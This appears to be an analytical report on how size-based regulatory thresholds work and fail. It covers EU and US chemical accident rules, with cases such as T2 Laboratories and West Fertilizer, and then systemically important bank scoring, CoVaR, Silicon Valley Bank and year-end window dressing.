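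Over those four years, the EU's accident database recorded 87 events, of which 62 were major accidents and most of the rest were near misses. That is between 15 and 16 major accidents a year. The Commission puts the figure at 22, down from a long-run average of just under 30, but 22 a year matches all 87 events. The count for 2022 is likely to rise, because reports can take up to two years to appear.

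The casualty figures are no more reliable. The Commission's text gives 40 deaths, but its chart of deaths in Seveso major accidents adds up to 24.

The European Commission's news article *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) said that installations were operating more safely. The underlying report treats the low number of accidents as evidence that the directive works. That is plausible, since the directive's duties address known causes of accidents, but the report does not compare covered sites with similar sites outside the directive, so better equipment or changes in European industry could explain part of any decline. By July 2026 the Commission was more cautious, telling reporters that "risks persist" and citing the 2019 fire in Rouen and the 2021 explosion in Leverkusen, according to AgenSIR's *Seveso disaster*.

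Most of the accidents published for 2019 to 2022 happened at upper-tier sites, although these make up fewer than half of the sites the directive covers. This is consistent with larger stocks being more dangerous, but it is little evidence about sites below the thresholds. The directive defines a major accident as one at an establishment it covers, so governments have no general duty to report accidents at smaller sites. The EU therefore lacks the figures to judge whether its threshold tonnages are too high. A government that suspects they are can set lower ones nationally, because EU countries may adopt stricter rules than the directive but not weaker ones.

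## What the United States chemical lists missed

The United States decides which chemical processes need special safety management mainly by the name and weight of the chemicals involved. Two federal agencies run separate programmes, each with its own list.

### Two agencies and two lists

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its Process Safety Management (PSM) standard in 1992, after the Bhopal disaster and a series of other accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2020) applies the standard to any process that involves a listed chemical at or above its threshold. OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* sets these thresholds by weight, such as 150 pounds for acrolein, a very poisonous liquid, and 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia. The standard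 also has a function-based trigger, which covers flammable gases and liquids as a class once a company has 10,000 pounds in one place.

Employers with a covered process must run a 14-part safety programme, which includes analysing what could go wrong, writing operating procedures and reviewing the hazards before changing the process.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the public and the environment through its Risk Management Program (RMP), which dates from 1996. A facility triggers the program when a single process holds more than the threshold amount of a listed toxic or flammable chemical. The operator must then take precautions similar to those under PSM and send EPA a plan that describes the facility's worst-case release and its accidents over the past five years.

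The two lists do not match, as a comparison in an energy department handbook shows (DOE, 2004). Chloromethyl methyl ether, an industrial chemical, has a threshold of 500 pounds under PSM and 5,000 under RMP. Chloropicrin, a fumigant once used as a chemical weapon, has a threshold of 500 pounds under PSM and none under RMP. Neither programme has a rule like Seveso's for adding different toxic chemicals together, so a process with 90% of the threshold for each of two poisons falls outside both.

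Both agencies also had to decide what to do about chemicals that are dangerous because they react. OSHA used ratings from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes fire codes and had rated 325 chemicals for instability on a scale from 0 to 4. OSHA listed the 38 that scored 3 or 4 in the 1975 edition. Congress had told EPA to consider reactivity, but EPA listed no chemical for it. EPA concluded that it had too little technical information to write criteria for reactive substances.

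### When the danger is in the mixture

A reactive hazard exists when chemicals could react and release heat or gas faster than their surroundings can safely absorb it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) describes three types. Some materials decompose violently when heated or struck. In a runaway reaction, the mixture produces heat faster than the cooling system removes it, and the rising temperature speeds up the reaction. Incompatible chemicals react violently when they touch.

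A chemical's tendency to decompose is close to being a property of the chemical itself, but the other dangers depend on temperature, batch size, impurities and whatever else is in the vessel. NFPA's ratings, which were designed to help emergency crews, left most of this out. They described how unstable a chemical is by itself or with water.

In April 1995, Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, was blending aluminium powder with sodium hydrosulfite when water got into the blender. The mixture heated up, gave off gas and ignited while workers were emptying the blender, and five of them died. NFPA rated the aluminium powder 1 and the sodium hydrosulfite 2, so neither was on OSHA's list. The customer that had ordered the blend rated it 3 on its safety data sheet, which would have met OSHA's cut-off, but NFPA had never rated the blend.

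### The 167 accidents

The Chemical Safety Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue rules. It searched more than 40 sources and found 167 serious reactive accidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. The board reported that over half of the 167 accidents involved chemicals that the OSHA and EPA rules did not cover.

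| Rule | Chemicals covered | Not covered | Unknown | Not covered, as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSM | 30% | 50% | 20% | 50/80 = 63% |
| RMP | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60/80 = 75% |

An accident involving chemicals on neither list must count as "not covered" under both rules. The board therefore either rounded up slightly to reach "over half" or included some accidents that it could not classify for PSM.

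The board could check whether a chemical was listed but usually not how much of it was present, so some of the "covered" accidents may have happened in processes that held less than the threshold. It also included accidents from before 1992, when PSM did not exist. The percentages therefore measure the lists' coverage, not whether PSM prevents accidents. They also don't show that unlisted chemicals are more dangerous than listed ones, because nobody counted how many plants used each kind.

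They do show that a longer list of the same type would have helped only a little. About 10% of the accidents involved chemicals that NFPA rated 3 or 4, and about 60% involved chemicals that it had either not rated or rated 0, meaning normally stable even in a fire. After the Napp explosion, six labour unions petitioned OSHA to revise the standard and consider adding chemicals rated 1 and 2. Adding them would have covered at most the remaining 30% of the accidents.

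Publicly available literature had already described the hazard in over 90% of the accidents, but it was hard to turn that literature into a list of names. NFPA's 325 rated chemicals alone form 52,650 possible pairs (325 × 324 / 2), not counting third ingredients or higher temperatures. The board concluded that lists of chemicals were "an inadequate approach" to reactive hazards. It asked OSHA and EPA to use objective criteria to cover dangerous combinations and process conditions.

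### T2 Laboratories: a process on neither list

T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive by a process that began with sodium metal and two organic liquids in a 2,450-gallon reactor. On 19 December 2007, the reactor's cooling failed during the company's 175th batch. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the intended reaction heated the mixture until the sodium began to react with the solvent, a second reaction that occurs above about 390°F and releases far more energy. The reactor burst with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people and injured 32, including 28 members of the public.

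T2 used no chemical on the PSM or RMP list. PSM could still have applied through its class of flammable liquids, generally those whose vapour can ignite below 100°F, but OSHA tested a mixture of the ingredients and found that it did not qualify. The function-based part of the trigger therefore failed too, because it measured how easily a liquid catches fire, while the danger at T2 was heat building up inside a closed vessel.

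PSM might have prevented the explosion if it had applied, because it would have required T2 to analyse the hazards of the process. One of T2's design consultants had recommended such an analysis, but the board found no evidence that the company did one. The board thought a thorough study would probably have led T2 to test the reaction and discover the limits of its cooling and pressure relief. One of the owners had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, but never above 380°F, about ten degrees below the temperature at which the second reaction starts.

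There are reasons for doubt, though. PSM does not explicitly require companies to examine reactive hazards, and T2 did not always follow the rules that applied to it. Its annual reports to emergency planners left out the toxic additive it made and stored by the thousands of pounds.

### West Fertilizer: a known chemical that nobody listed

On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company, a farm supplier in West, Texas, set off an explosion of ammonium nitrate fertiliser. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) counts 15 deaths, including 12 emergency responders, and more than 260 injuries. Some 20 to 30 tons detonated, causing about $230 million in damage, according to DTN's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016).

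This accident did not require an unusual combination of chemicals. Ammonium nitrate had destroyed the plant at Toulouse 12 years earlier, and European legislators had revised its entries in response. According to Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures, including by regulators, led to explosion that claimed 15 lives*, which summarises the board's findings, OSHA had mistakenly left ammonium nitrate off the PSM list, although its reactivity would have qualified it. The company's ammonia tanks survived the blast. The RMP rules applied to those tanks but not to the ammonium nitrate, as Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion* notes.

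The T2 accident showed a weakness of any list of single chemicals, but the hazard at West could have been listed and was missed because the list was poorly maintained. Adding ammonium nitrate would have helped only with a suitable threshold. The Seveso rules list it, yet ordinary fertiliser-grade material reaches their lower tier only at 1,250 tonnes, many times the amount that exploded at West.

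OSHA had a storage rule for ammonium nitrate, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that following it would not have been enough to prevent such a disaster. In January 2016 the board asked EPA to add the chemical to the RMP list, and asked OSHA either to cover it under PSM or to strengthen the storage rule. The board's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* also called for existing sites to phase out storage bins made of wood and other combustible materials.

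EPA left ammonium nitrate out of its January 2017 amendments and told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that it planned no immediate action. The board recorded this as an unacceptable response and planned to petition the agency, according to its *Status Change Summary* (2019). In February 2023 EPA changed its position and said it would evaluate a listing "in a future action", according to the board's *Status Change Summary* (2023).

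The Agricultural Retailers Association, which represents fertiliser dealers, opposed both listings. According to Feedstuffs' *West Fertilizer explosion scrutinized*, the association argued that RMP mainly covers releases into the air, while ammonium nitrate is a dry solid that does not drift off as a gas. It also argued that PSM is meant for manufacturers, and West only stored and sold its products. The association preferred that OSHA update its storage rule.

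The association's point about PSM is fair. A 14-part programme designed for chemical plants is poorly suited to a fertiliser store, where the most useful precautions are specific and simple, such as non-combustible bins. The board was willing to accept a better storage rule. The argument about air releases is weaker, because Congress created RMP to prevent accidents that harm the public and told EPA to consider reactivity. The association also said that applying PSM to fertiliser retailers would cost the industry more than $100 million. That is less than half the damage at West, but the comparison is of little use without an estimate of how many such explosions the rule would prevent.

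### New Jersey measures the heat

Runaway reactions had caused two serious explosions in New Jersey in eight years, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* (2003). In August 2003 the state added reactive hazards to its own accident prevention rules (New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection, 2003).

The amended rules still name some substances that are reactive by themselves, such as those that react with water or ignite in air. For mixtures, the New Jersey Administrative Code uses a functional test. A company first checks whether any ingredient, product or by-product of an intentional reaction contains a listed functional group. A functional group is a cluster of atoms, such as the nitro group in TNT, that makes different molecules react in similar ways. If the company finds one, it calculates the heat of reaction (the energy released per gram), which determines the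 mixture's threshold quantity, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Threshold Quantity Applicability*.

The state's 2002 proposal shows the reasoning. It would have covered reactions that release 100 calories per gram, enough to heat the same weight of water from freezing to boiling. The threshold would be the quantity that could produce a pressure wave of 2.3 pounds per square inch 100 metres away. Suppose that such a blast takes a fixed amount of energy E, and that the same share of the heat goes into the blast each time. The threshold Q for a mixture that releases h calories per gram is then

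Q = E / h.

If a mixture at 100 calories per gram had a threshold of 12,000 pounds (an invented figure), one at 400 would have a threshold of 3,000 pounds. The tonnage thresholds for toxic substances in the Seveso rules are not derived this way.

ioMosaic's *Understanding NJ TCPA for Effective Reactivity Management*, from a safety consultancy, expected the rules to cover 30 substances and 43 chemical groups and to affect about 40 companies. Industry representatives warned EPA, which was considering the New Jersey model, that the calculations would be extremely burdensome for small firms, according to PFFC's *EPA Considering NJ Model for Regulating Reactive Chemicals*.

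The test for mixtures applies only to substances that a company combines on purpose. In the board's study, 36% of accidents arose from incompatible chemicals, which companies do not usually mean to combine. A rule about intended reactions could still have helped at a plant like T2, where the owners probably did not know about the second reaction but knew that the first gave off heat. A duty to measure that heat might have prompted further tests.

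Nobody appears to have published a comparison of reactive accidents in New Jersey before and after 2003, and an effect would be hard to detect because explosions are rare. At a rate of two every eight years, if explosions occurred at random and the rules had changed nothing, the state would have about an 8% chance of going ten years without one (e^−2.5). Counts of smaller incidents, or of companies that redesigned a process after doing the calculation, would show an effect sooner.

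### Why the federal lists stayed

The chemical and petroleum industries objected mainly to the cost. In 1996 their trade associations told OSHA that the unions' changes would greatly increase compliance costs without substantial benefits, and that small businesses would bear much of the increase. They had considered other ways to regulate reactive chemicals and found technical difficulties with each. EHS Today reported that at the board's hearing in 2002, a chemical industry representative called voluntary guidance and better training the best way to reduce accidents, but was prepared to consider some performance-based regulation.

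Laboratory testing costs money, but the board found that free or inexpensive software and reference books could identify many reactive hazards without a test. The companies it surveyed generally did not use the software. These tools may not have been enough for T2, because the board found no published information on the reactive hazards of its process.

EPA also gave a legal reason. The Clean Air Act requires it to regulate through a "list of substances", and EPA reads this as barring it from regulating whole classes of substances. CDC gave much the same answer when a commenter asked it to replace the select agent list. The board advised EPA to ask Congress for wider powers if it needed them.

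Lists are also easier to enforce, because an inspector needs only a chemical's name and weight. The board considered a trigger that would apply whenever a company's own hazard evaluation showed that a catastrophe was possible, but acknowledged that companies and regulators would need expertise to use it. Such a trigger would also depend on the company recognising the danger, and T2 did not recognise it.

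A two-stage trigger would reduce that problem. The board suggested using industry codes, which the government uses to classify businesses, as one objective criterion. OSHA could use these codes to require every chemical manufacturer to screen its reactions, then apply the full programme only to those above a set heat of reaction. Chemical manufacturing accounted for about 70% of the 167 accidents in the study. The first stage would have covered T2, but not a fertiliser dealer such as West.

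OSHA and EPA can already act on unlisted hazards under "general duty" clauses, which are standards in Kaplow's sense. OSHA's clause requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards. To enforce it, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard. It often does this by citing an industry standard, but in 2002 none existed for managing reactive hazards. By then, EPA had only once issued an order under its own clause for a reactive hazard.

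OSHA dropped reactive hazards from its regulatory plans in December 2001 and asked for information on possible changes to PSM in December 2013. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, OSHA was still evaluating how best to address reactive hazards in October 2021, 19 years after the board's study. By then it had at least started collecting data on reactive incidents.

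EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, proposes to reduce the burden of RMP by revising amendments the agency adopted in 2024, including requirements on analysing safer technologies. The agency wants to avoid duplication and bring RMP closer to PSM, according to AIHA's *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The board had also wanted the two programmes to be more compatible, but it wanted both expanded to cover reactive hazards. Matching RMP to PSM as it stands would not add that coverage. By 7 August, comments had closed and a final rule was expected later in the year, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

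### Staying below the threshold

A quantity threshold gives companies a reason to hold less of a listed chemical. The board's accident records seldom include quantities, so they can't be used to measure how often American sites cut or divide their stocks to stay below a threshold. Kaplow's evidence that firms stay small to avoid other kinds of regulation makes the practice plausible, but it doesn't cover chemical sites. The effect on safety depends on how a company stays below the threshold.

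A hypothetical plant uses 120,000 pounds of ammonia a year. It receives 10,000 pounds every month and keeps 2,000 in reserve, so it holds up to 12,000 pounds and PSM applies. If it switches to 16 deliveries of 7,500 pounds a year, its maximum falls to 9,500 pounds and PSM no longer applies. The largest possible leak is then about 21% smaller, which benefits the neighbours, but workers connect and disconnect hoses a third more often, and each transfer could cause a leak.

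Leaving PSM also ends the legal duty to analyse hazards and review changes. If those duties had halved the chance of a major leak, that chance would double, and the expected amount released would rise by 58% (2 × 9,500 / 12,000 = 1.58).

The plant could instead divide its 12,000 pounds between two tanks. They would have to be unconnected and well apart, because OSHA treats connected vessels, and separate ones close enough to be involved in the same release, as a single process. If each tank is as likely to fail as the original, the plant can expect twice as many accidents of half the size, so the expected release is unchanged. Splitting still reduces the expected harm if harm grows faster than quantity. For example, if a leak twice as large does four times the harm, using two half-sized tanks halves the expected harm. Paying a distributor to store the surplus elsewhere mostly moves the risk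 to the distributor's neighbours. Replacing the ammonia with something less dangerous would reduce the total risk.

Smaller quantities have another benefit in a reactor, because a small batch loses heat more easily. T2's one-litre laboratory reactor needed no cooling and sometimes had to be heated, while the full-sized one depended on its cooling system. For vessels of the same shape, halving the volume gives about 26% more surface per gallon for heat to escape through. In 2005 T2 increased its batches by a third, and the board found no record that it analysed the new risks.

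## Size thresholds and scores for systemically important banks

A bank is systemically important if its failure would impose large costs on the wider financial system. Depositors may respond to the failure by pulling their savings out of other banks that look similar, and if those banks then stop lending, businesses that never dealt with the first bank cannot borrow.

The bank's owners bear only part of those costs, so they have too little reason to avoid them. Lenders who expect a government rescue may also charge the bank less for taking risks. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, decided that the most important global banks should hold extra capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before creditors lose anything.

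### How the global score works

The scoring rules in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* give five categories an equal weight of 20%.

| Category | What supervisors measure |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, including loans, investments and commitments |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms; securities issued |
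| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting, trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities held for trading or sale |

Supervisors divide a bank's amount for each indicator by the total for a large sample of banks, which includes the world's 75 largest, and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 300 basis points on size. Since size is a fifth of the overall score, this adds 60 basis points to it. A bank becomes a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) at 130 basis points, so this bank would need another 70 from the other four categories.

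The cut-off is the first of several steps. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, the surcharges, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, are:

| Score (basis points) | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130 to 229 | 1.0% |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5% |
| 330 to 429 | 2.0% |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5% |
| 530 to 629 | 3.5% |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counted more heavily. A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs another €5 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230.

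Suppose a bank scores 300 on size, 250 on cross-border activity, 300 on interconnectedness, 900 on substitutability and 200 on complexity. The average is 390, but the Committee caps substitutability at 500, which lowers the average to 310 and the surcharge from 2.0% to 1.5%. The Committee added the cap in 2013 because the category affected banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody more than intended. The Seveso drafters made a similar correction when they adjusted tonnages for individual chemicals.

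The categories have equal weights, but a euro adds more to a bank's score in some categories than in others. At the end of 2024, the banks in the sample had €112 trillion of total exposures but only €756 billion of "Level 3" assets, which banks value with models because there are no usable market prices. A bank would need about €56 billion of extra exposures to add one basis point to its overall score through size, but only about €1.1 billion of extra Level 3 assets to do so through complexity. The formula treats these amounts as equivalent without requiring evidence that they are equally dangerous.

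Supervisors can designate a bank as systemically important even if it scores below 130. The Committee expects such cases to be rare and requires documented evidence. A home supervisor also needs a stronger justification to lower a bank's requirement than to raise it, which makes it harder to favour a national champion.

### Why the score leaves out the chance of failure

The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, so a cautious bank can score higher than a reckless one half its size. In a cover note to the original rules, the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2011) describes the indicators behind the score as proxies for the potential impact of a bank's distress. Banks asked for indicators that reflected how risky their assets were, but the Committee refused.

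Supervisors then use the surcharge to reduce the probability of failure. If a large bank's failure would cost four times as much as a smaller bank's, their expected costs are equal only if the large bank is a quarter as likely to fail. The Committee's analysis on this basis gave a range of roughly 1% to 8% of risk-weighted assets in extra capital, and the Committee chose figures in the lower half. Because the range is so wide, the surcharges seem to depend heavily on judgement, even though a bank's position in the table is calculated.

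The Committee also had to decide whether scores should be absolute or relative. Banks pointed out that if supervisors updated the global totals every year, a bank that shrank along with all the others would not lower its score. In 2011 the Committee agreed to keep the totals fixed for three years at a time. It reversed this decision two years later because it could not adequately remove the effect of exchange rates, and because a large update every third year could suddenly move banks into different buckets.

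Annual updates stop ordinary growth from bringing more banks over the cut-off, which has stayed at 130 since the Committee set it from end-2012 data. But they also prevent the scores from reflecting growth that the banks share. If every bank in the sample doubled its exposures, derivatives and borrowing, every score would stay the same, even though the banking system could do far more damage.

### CoVaR: measuring the effect on the system

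Economists have tried to measure a bank's effect on the system more directly. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2011) wrote *CoVaR* in response to how losses in the crisis spread from investment vehicles to ordinary banks and then to investment banks.

Their measure starts from value at risk, a loss threshold that a firm or system exceeds only with a set small probability. If the financial system's 1% weekly value at risk is €100 billion, for example, the system loses more than that in only one week out of a hundred. CoVaR is the same threshold calculated on the condition that a particular bank is in a given state. As Adrian and Brunnermeier define it, a bank's contribution to systemic risk is a difference between two such thresholds:

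ΔCoVaR = (system's value at risk when the bank is in distress) − (system's value at risk when the bank is in its median state)

A bank is in distress here when its losses reach its value at risk. If the system's value at risk is €100 billion in a bank's typical week and €160 billion when that bank is in distress, the bank's ΔCoVaR is €60 billion. Another bank of the same size might raise the system's value at risk only to €110 billion. A threshold based on total assets would not distinguish the two banks.

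*CoVaR* (Adrian and Brunnermeier, 2016) found that a bank's size predicts its CoVaR, but so do leverage (how much the bank borrows relative to its capital), asset price booms and a reliance on short-term borrowing to fund long-term assets. This supports using size as a proxy but suggests that size alone leaves out a good deal. The paper also presented a forward-looking version, whose value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of banks' CoVaR during the crisis. That would have been a useful early warning, but a bank required to hold billions in extra capital could reasonably object to a forecast that missed so much.

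In *Global systemically important banks* (2013), the Basel Committee rejected using models to estimate each bank's contribution to systemic risk. It said the models were at a very early stage, doubted that their results were robust, and noted that they might not capture every way a bank is systemically important. It gave these reasons for models in general and did not single out CoVaR.

CoVaR is also hard to apply to some banks, because researchers usually estimate it from market prices and some cooperative banks in the global sample, such as France's Crédit Mutuel, have no publicly traded shares. A bank can work out its Basel score from published totals and see how selling a business would change it, but it would struggle to do the same with a CoVaR estimate, which depends on share prices and on the period the modeller chooses.

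A high ΔCoVaR also doesn't prove that the bank causes the system's losses. If a property crash hurts all banks at once, each bank's bad weeks will coincide with the system's. Extra capital at one bank might protect that bank but do little about the shared exposure. An effect-based measure can therefore identify the right danger but be a poor guide to which firm should face a stricter rule.

### The American asset lines

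The United States also uses a much simpler trigger, a bank's total assets. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Nonbank financial firms could be placed under stricter supervision through a separate designation process.

The $50 billion threshold covered many regional banks that mainly took deposits and made loans. Their supporters argued that the law treated them like Wall Street firms whose collapse could spread around the world. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatic coverage to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply the stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets if it saw a reason to. The Federal Reserve then sorted large banks into tiers by size and other signs of risk, an approach known as tailoring.

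### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, which placed it in a more lightly regulated tier. It was exempt from the standard requirement to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. Its regulatory capital also did not reflect unrealised losses on its bonds, which had fallen in value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies and investors who knew one another.

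When Silicon Valley Bank revealed losses from selling bonds in March 2023, customers rushed to withdraw their money. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Two days later, federal officials invoked a legal exception for systemic risk that let them protect all of its deposits, including those above the insurance limit. They did the same for Signature Bank, which was smaller.

Silicon Valley Bank would not have met the global score's cut-off either. It had $209 billion in assets. Treating that as €209 billion, which slightly overstates its size, the bank would have had 0.2% of the sample's €102.6 trillion in total exposures at the end of 2022, or about 20 basis points on the size indicator. If it had held the same share of every other indicator, its overall score would have been about 20, against a cut-off of 130.

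Officials feared that depositors would run from other banks with similar weaknesses. On this view, part of the hazard was spread across the many medium-sized banks that had large uninsured deposits and held bonds that had lost value. An asset threshold high enough to exempt each of these banks individually could not have addressed a weakness they shared.

The rescue does not prove that the bank's failure would have caused a wider crisis. Officials had a weekend to decide, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had let large depositors take losses. Stricter rules might not have saved the bank, because the Federal Reserve's stress tests at the time focused on recessions with falling interest rates. Credit Suisse carried the global surcharge and still needed a state-backed takeover by UBS later the same month. A trigger can identify a dangerous bank even if the duties it imposes are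 not enough to prevent the bank's failure.

Supervision was also weak. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) describes a speech in which Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, drew on an independent review of the failure. She blamed committees that delayed action and a structure that separated responsibility for supervision from the staff who carried it out. If she is right, a lower asset threshold would not have helped unless supervisors had acted on what the stricter rules revealed. But the case for the lighter tier is still weak, because rules on liquid assets and unrealised losses would have addressed the bank's two main vulnerabilities.

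### Window dressing at the end of the year

A chemical plant can stay below a threshold by dividing its stock or holding less of it. When supervisors measure most of a bank's indicators on a single date, the bank has the cheaper option of shrinking its positions shortly before that date and rebuilding them afterwards. This is called window dressing.

Suppose a bank has a score of 235, €500 billion of risk-weighted assets and 6% of the sample's privately traded derivatives. Reducing its score to 229 would cut its surcharge from 1.5% to 1.0% and its required capital by €2.5 billion. It could do this by temporarily closing about 15% of its derivatives, or about €6.4 trillion measured by the face value used to calculate payments. Banks can sometimes cancel large numbers of offsetting contracts with little effect on their risk.

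Customers may trade less during the holidays, so a drop in December does not by itself show that banks are doing this deliberately. A convincing study has to compare banks that stand to gain from a lower score with banks that do not, and check whether their positions recover in January. Naylor, Corrias and Welz tried to isolate the effect of the rules in a working paper that the Basel Committee cited in its March 2024 proposal. They used data from one of the Committee's quantitative impact studies, in which banks report detailed figures to their supervisors, and concluded that the scoring framework itself encourages window dressing.

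The Committee's research attributed about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing by G-SIBs, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*. The adjustments were especially large in derivatives. This suggests that the score understates some banks' importance during the rest of the year. It also suggests that a supervisor who treated every December decline as evasion would be mistaken for roughly half of the total decline.

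The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) calls the practice "unacceptable" and warns that it could disrupt financial markets. When several large banks withdraw from a market in the same week, their customers may find it harder to borrow or hedge their risks, so a trigger meant to protect the financial system can strain it once a year.

Three trade associations for banks and other financial firms, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal was not based on robust evidence of window dressing. They have an interest in that conclusion because their members would bear the cost of any change. Their objection concerns how much of the decline is deliberate, but the incentive exists regardless because it follows directly from how the score works.

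### Growing up to an asset line, or jumping over it

A bank cannot easily hide tens of billions of dollars in loans for a week, so an asset threshold is more likely to affect how it grows. Suppose a bank earns 1% a year on its assets, and crossing a $100 billion threshold adds a fixed $100 million a year in compliance costs. Just below the threshold, it earns about $1 billion. At $105 billion, it earns $1.05 billion before compliance costs and $950 million after them. Crossing the threshold leaves the bank better off only once its assets pass $110 billion.

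The owners can therefore keep the bank just below $100 billion or buy another bank and end up well above $110 billion. A threshold intended to limit the danger from large banks may thus encourage mergers that create larger ones. It may also keep a bank smaller than it would have been, which reduces the damage if it fails alone but not if several similar banks fail together.

Both responses would leave a cluster of banks just below the line, sometimes called bunching, and unusually few just above it. A cluster could also arise by chance, since there are few American banks of this size. The 2018 law offers a better test. If banks had been avoiding the $50 billion line, the cluster there should have thinned out once Congress raised the threshold, and banks just below the line should have grown or merged faster than similar banks further away.

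The test is imperfect because banks may have expected the change and started planning mergers before it became law, and because interest rates and taxes were changing at about the same time. Comparing these banks with ones well below the old threshold would address some of these problems, since the smaller banks faced the same economy but gained less from the new law.

### Averages, smaller steps and indexing

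The most direct remedy for window dressing is to measure banks over the whole year. In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed that banks report most indicators as averages. It considered averaging daily, monthly or quarterly figures and saw benefits in using daily ones, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*.

Frequency matters a great deal. Suppose the bank in the derivatives example cuts its score by six basis points during the last ten working days of December and then rebuilds its positions.

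| How supervisors measure the year | Reduction in the reported score |
|---|---|
| Year-end only | 6.0 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 6 / 4 = 1.5 |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 6 / 12 = 0.5 |
| Average of 250 working days | 6 × 10 / 250 = 0.24 |

With quarterly figures, the bank could still get the full reduction by repeating the manoeuvre four times a year, but daily figures would require it to keep its derivatives lower all year, as the surcharge is meant to encourage. Daily reporting costs more, particularly for indicators that a bank does not already calculate every day.

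The Committee closed its consultation in June 2024 and appears not to have issued a final standard as of early December 2026. The Federal Reserve proposed its own changes in March 2026, including averaging some indicators, according to the Federal Register notice.

The American proposal would also change surcharges in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of the current 0.5, according to Jones Day's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* (2026). For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, crossing a boundary would require $1 billion in extra capital instead of $5 billion. This would weaken the incentive to stop just short of a boundary. But more banks would be close to one at any time, so a small reduction in the score would lower a bank's surcharge more often. Smaller steps therefore work best together with averaging.

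Indexing is meant to keep a threshold from becoming stricter as prices and the economy grow. American G-SIBs calculate two scores and face the higher of the two surcharges. The first score follows the Basel method. The second multiplies each amount by a fixed coefficient, so the score rises as the bank grows, even if the economy grows just as fast. It also counts short-term wholesale funding, money borrowed from large investors who can quickly withdraw it.

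Suppose that every bank doubles in size while the economy grows by 50%. The methods treat the size of any one bank quite differently:

| Method | Change in the size component of the score |
|---|---|
| Share of the global sample | None |
| Fixed coefficient | Doubles |
| Coefficient indexed to the economy | Rises by a third (2 / 1.5 = 1.33) |

Indexing to the economy has an advantage over the Basel method because it shows when the banking system is outgrowing the economy. The Federal Reserve proposed a one-time adjustment to the coefficients, followed by annual updates for inflation and economic growth. Jones Day reports that the changes together would reduce the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%.

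Writing for the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that economic growth alone has raised surcharges because the coefficients are fixed, and that the proposal only partly corrects for this. Schroeder (2026) reports in *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks* that Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, called the changes "unnecessary and unwise" and estimated that the eight American G-SIBs would save about $60 billion in capital.

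The case for annual indexing is good, because a bank that grows only as fast as the economy has not obviously become more dangerous relative to it. The case for also compensating banks for past growth is less clear, because it depends on whether the original surcharges were high enough, and they were near the low end of what the Committee's analysis supported. However, American surcharges are often higher than the global minimum. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported in December that six American banks faced larger surcharges under US rules than under the Basel method.

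EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that Bowman expected to finalise the Federal Reserve's surcharge rule shortly, without giving a date. Bank executives no longer expected major changes to the text, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

Indexing of thresholds based only on total assets was further behind. The Federal Reserve was still preparing a proposal to update the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years. In September, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) reported on a Senate bill to index bank thresholds, which could update those that Congress has written into law.

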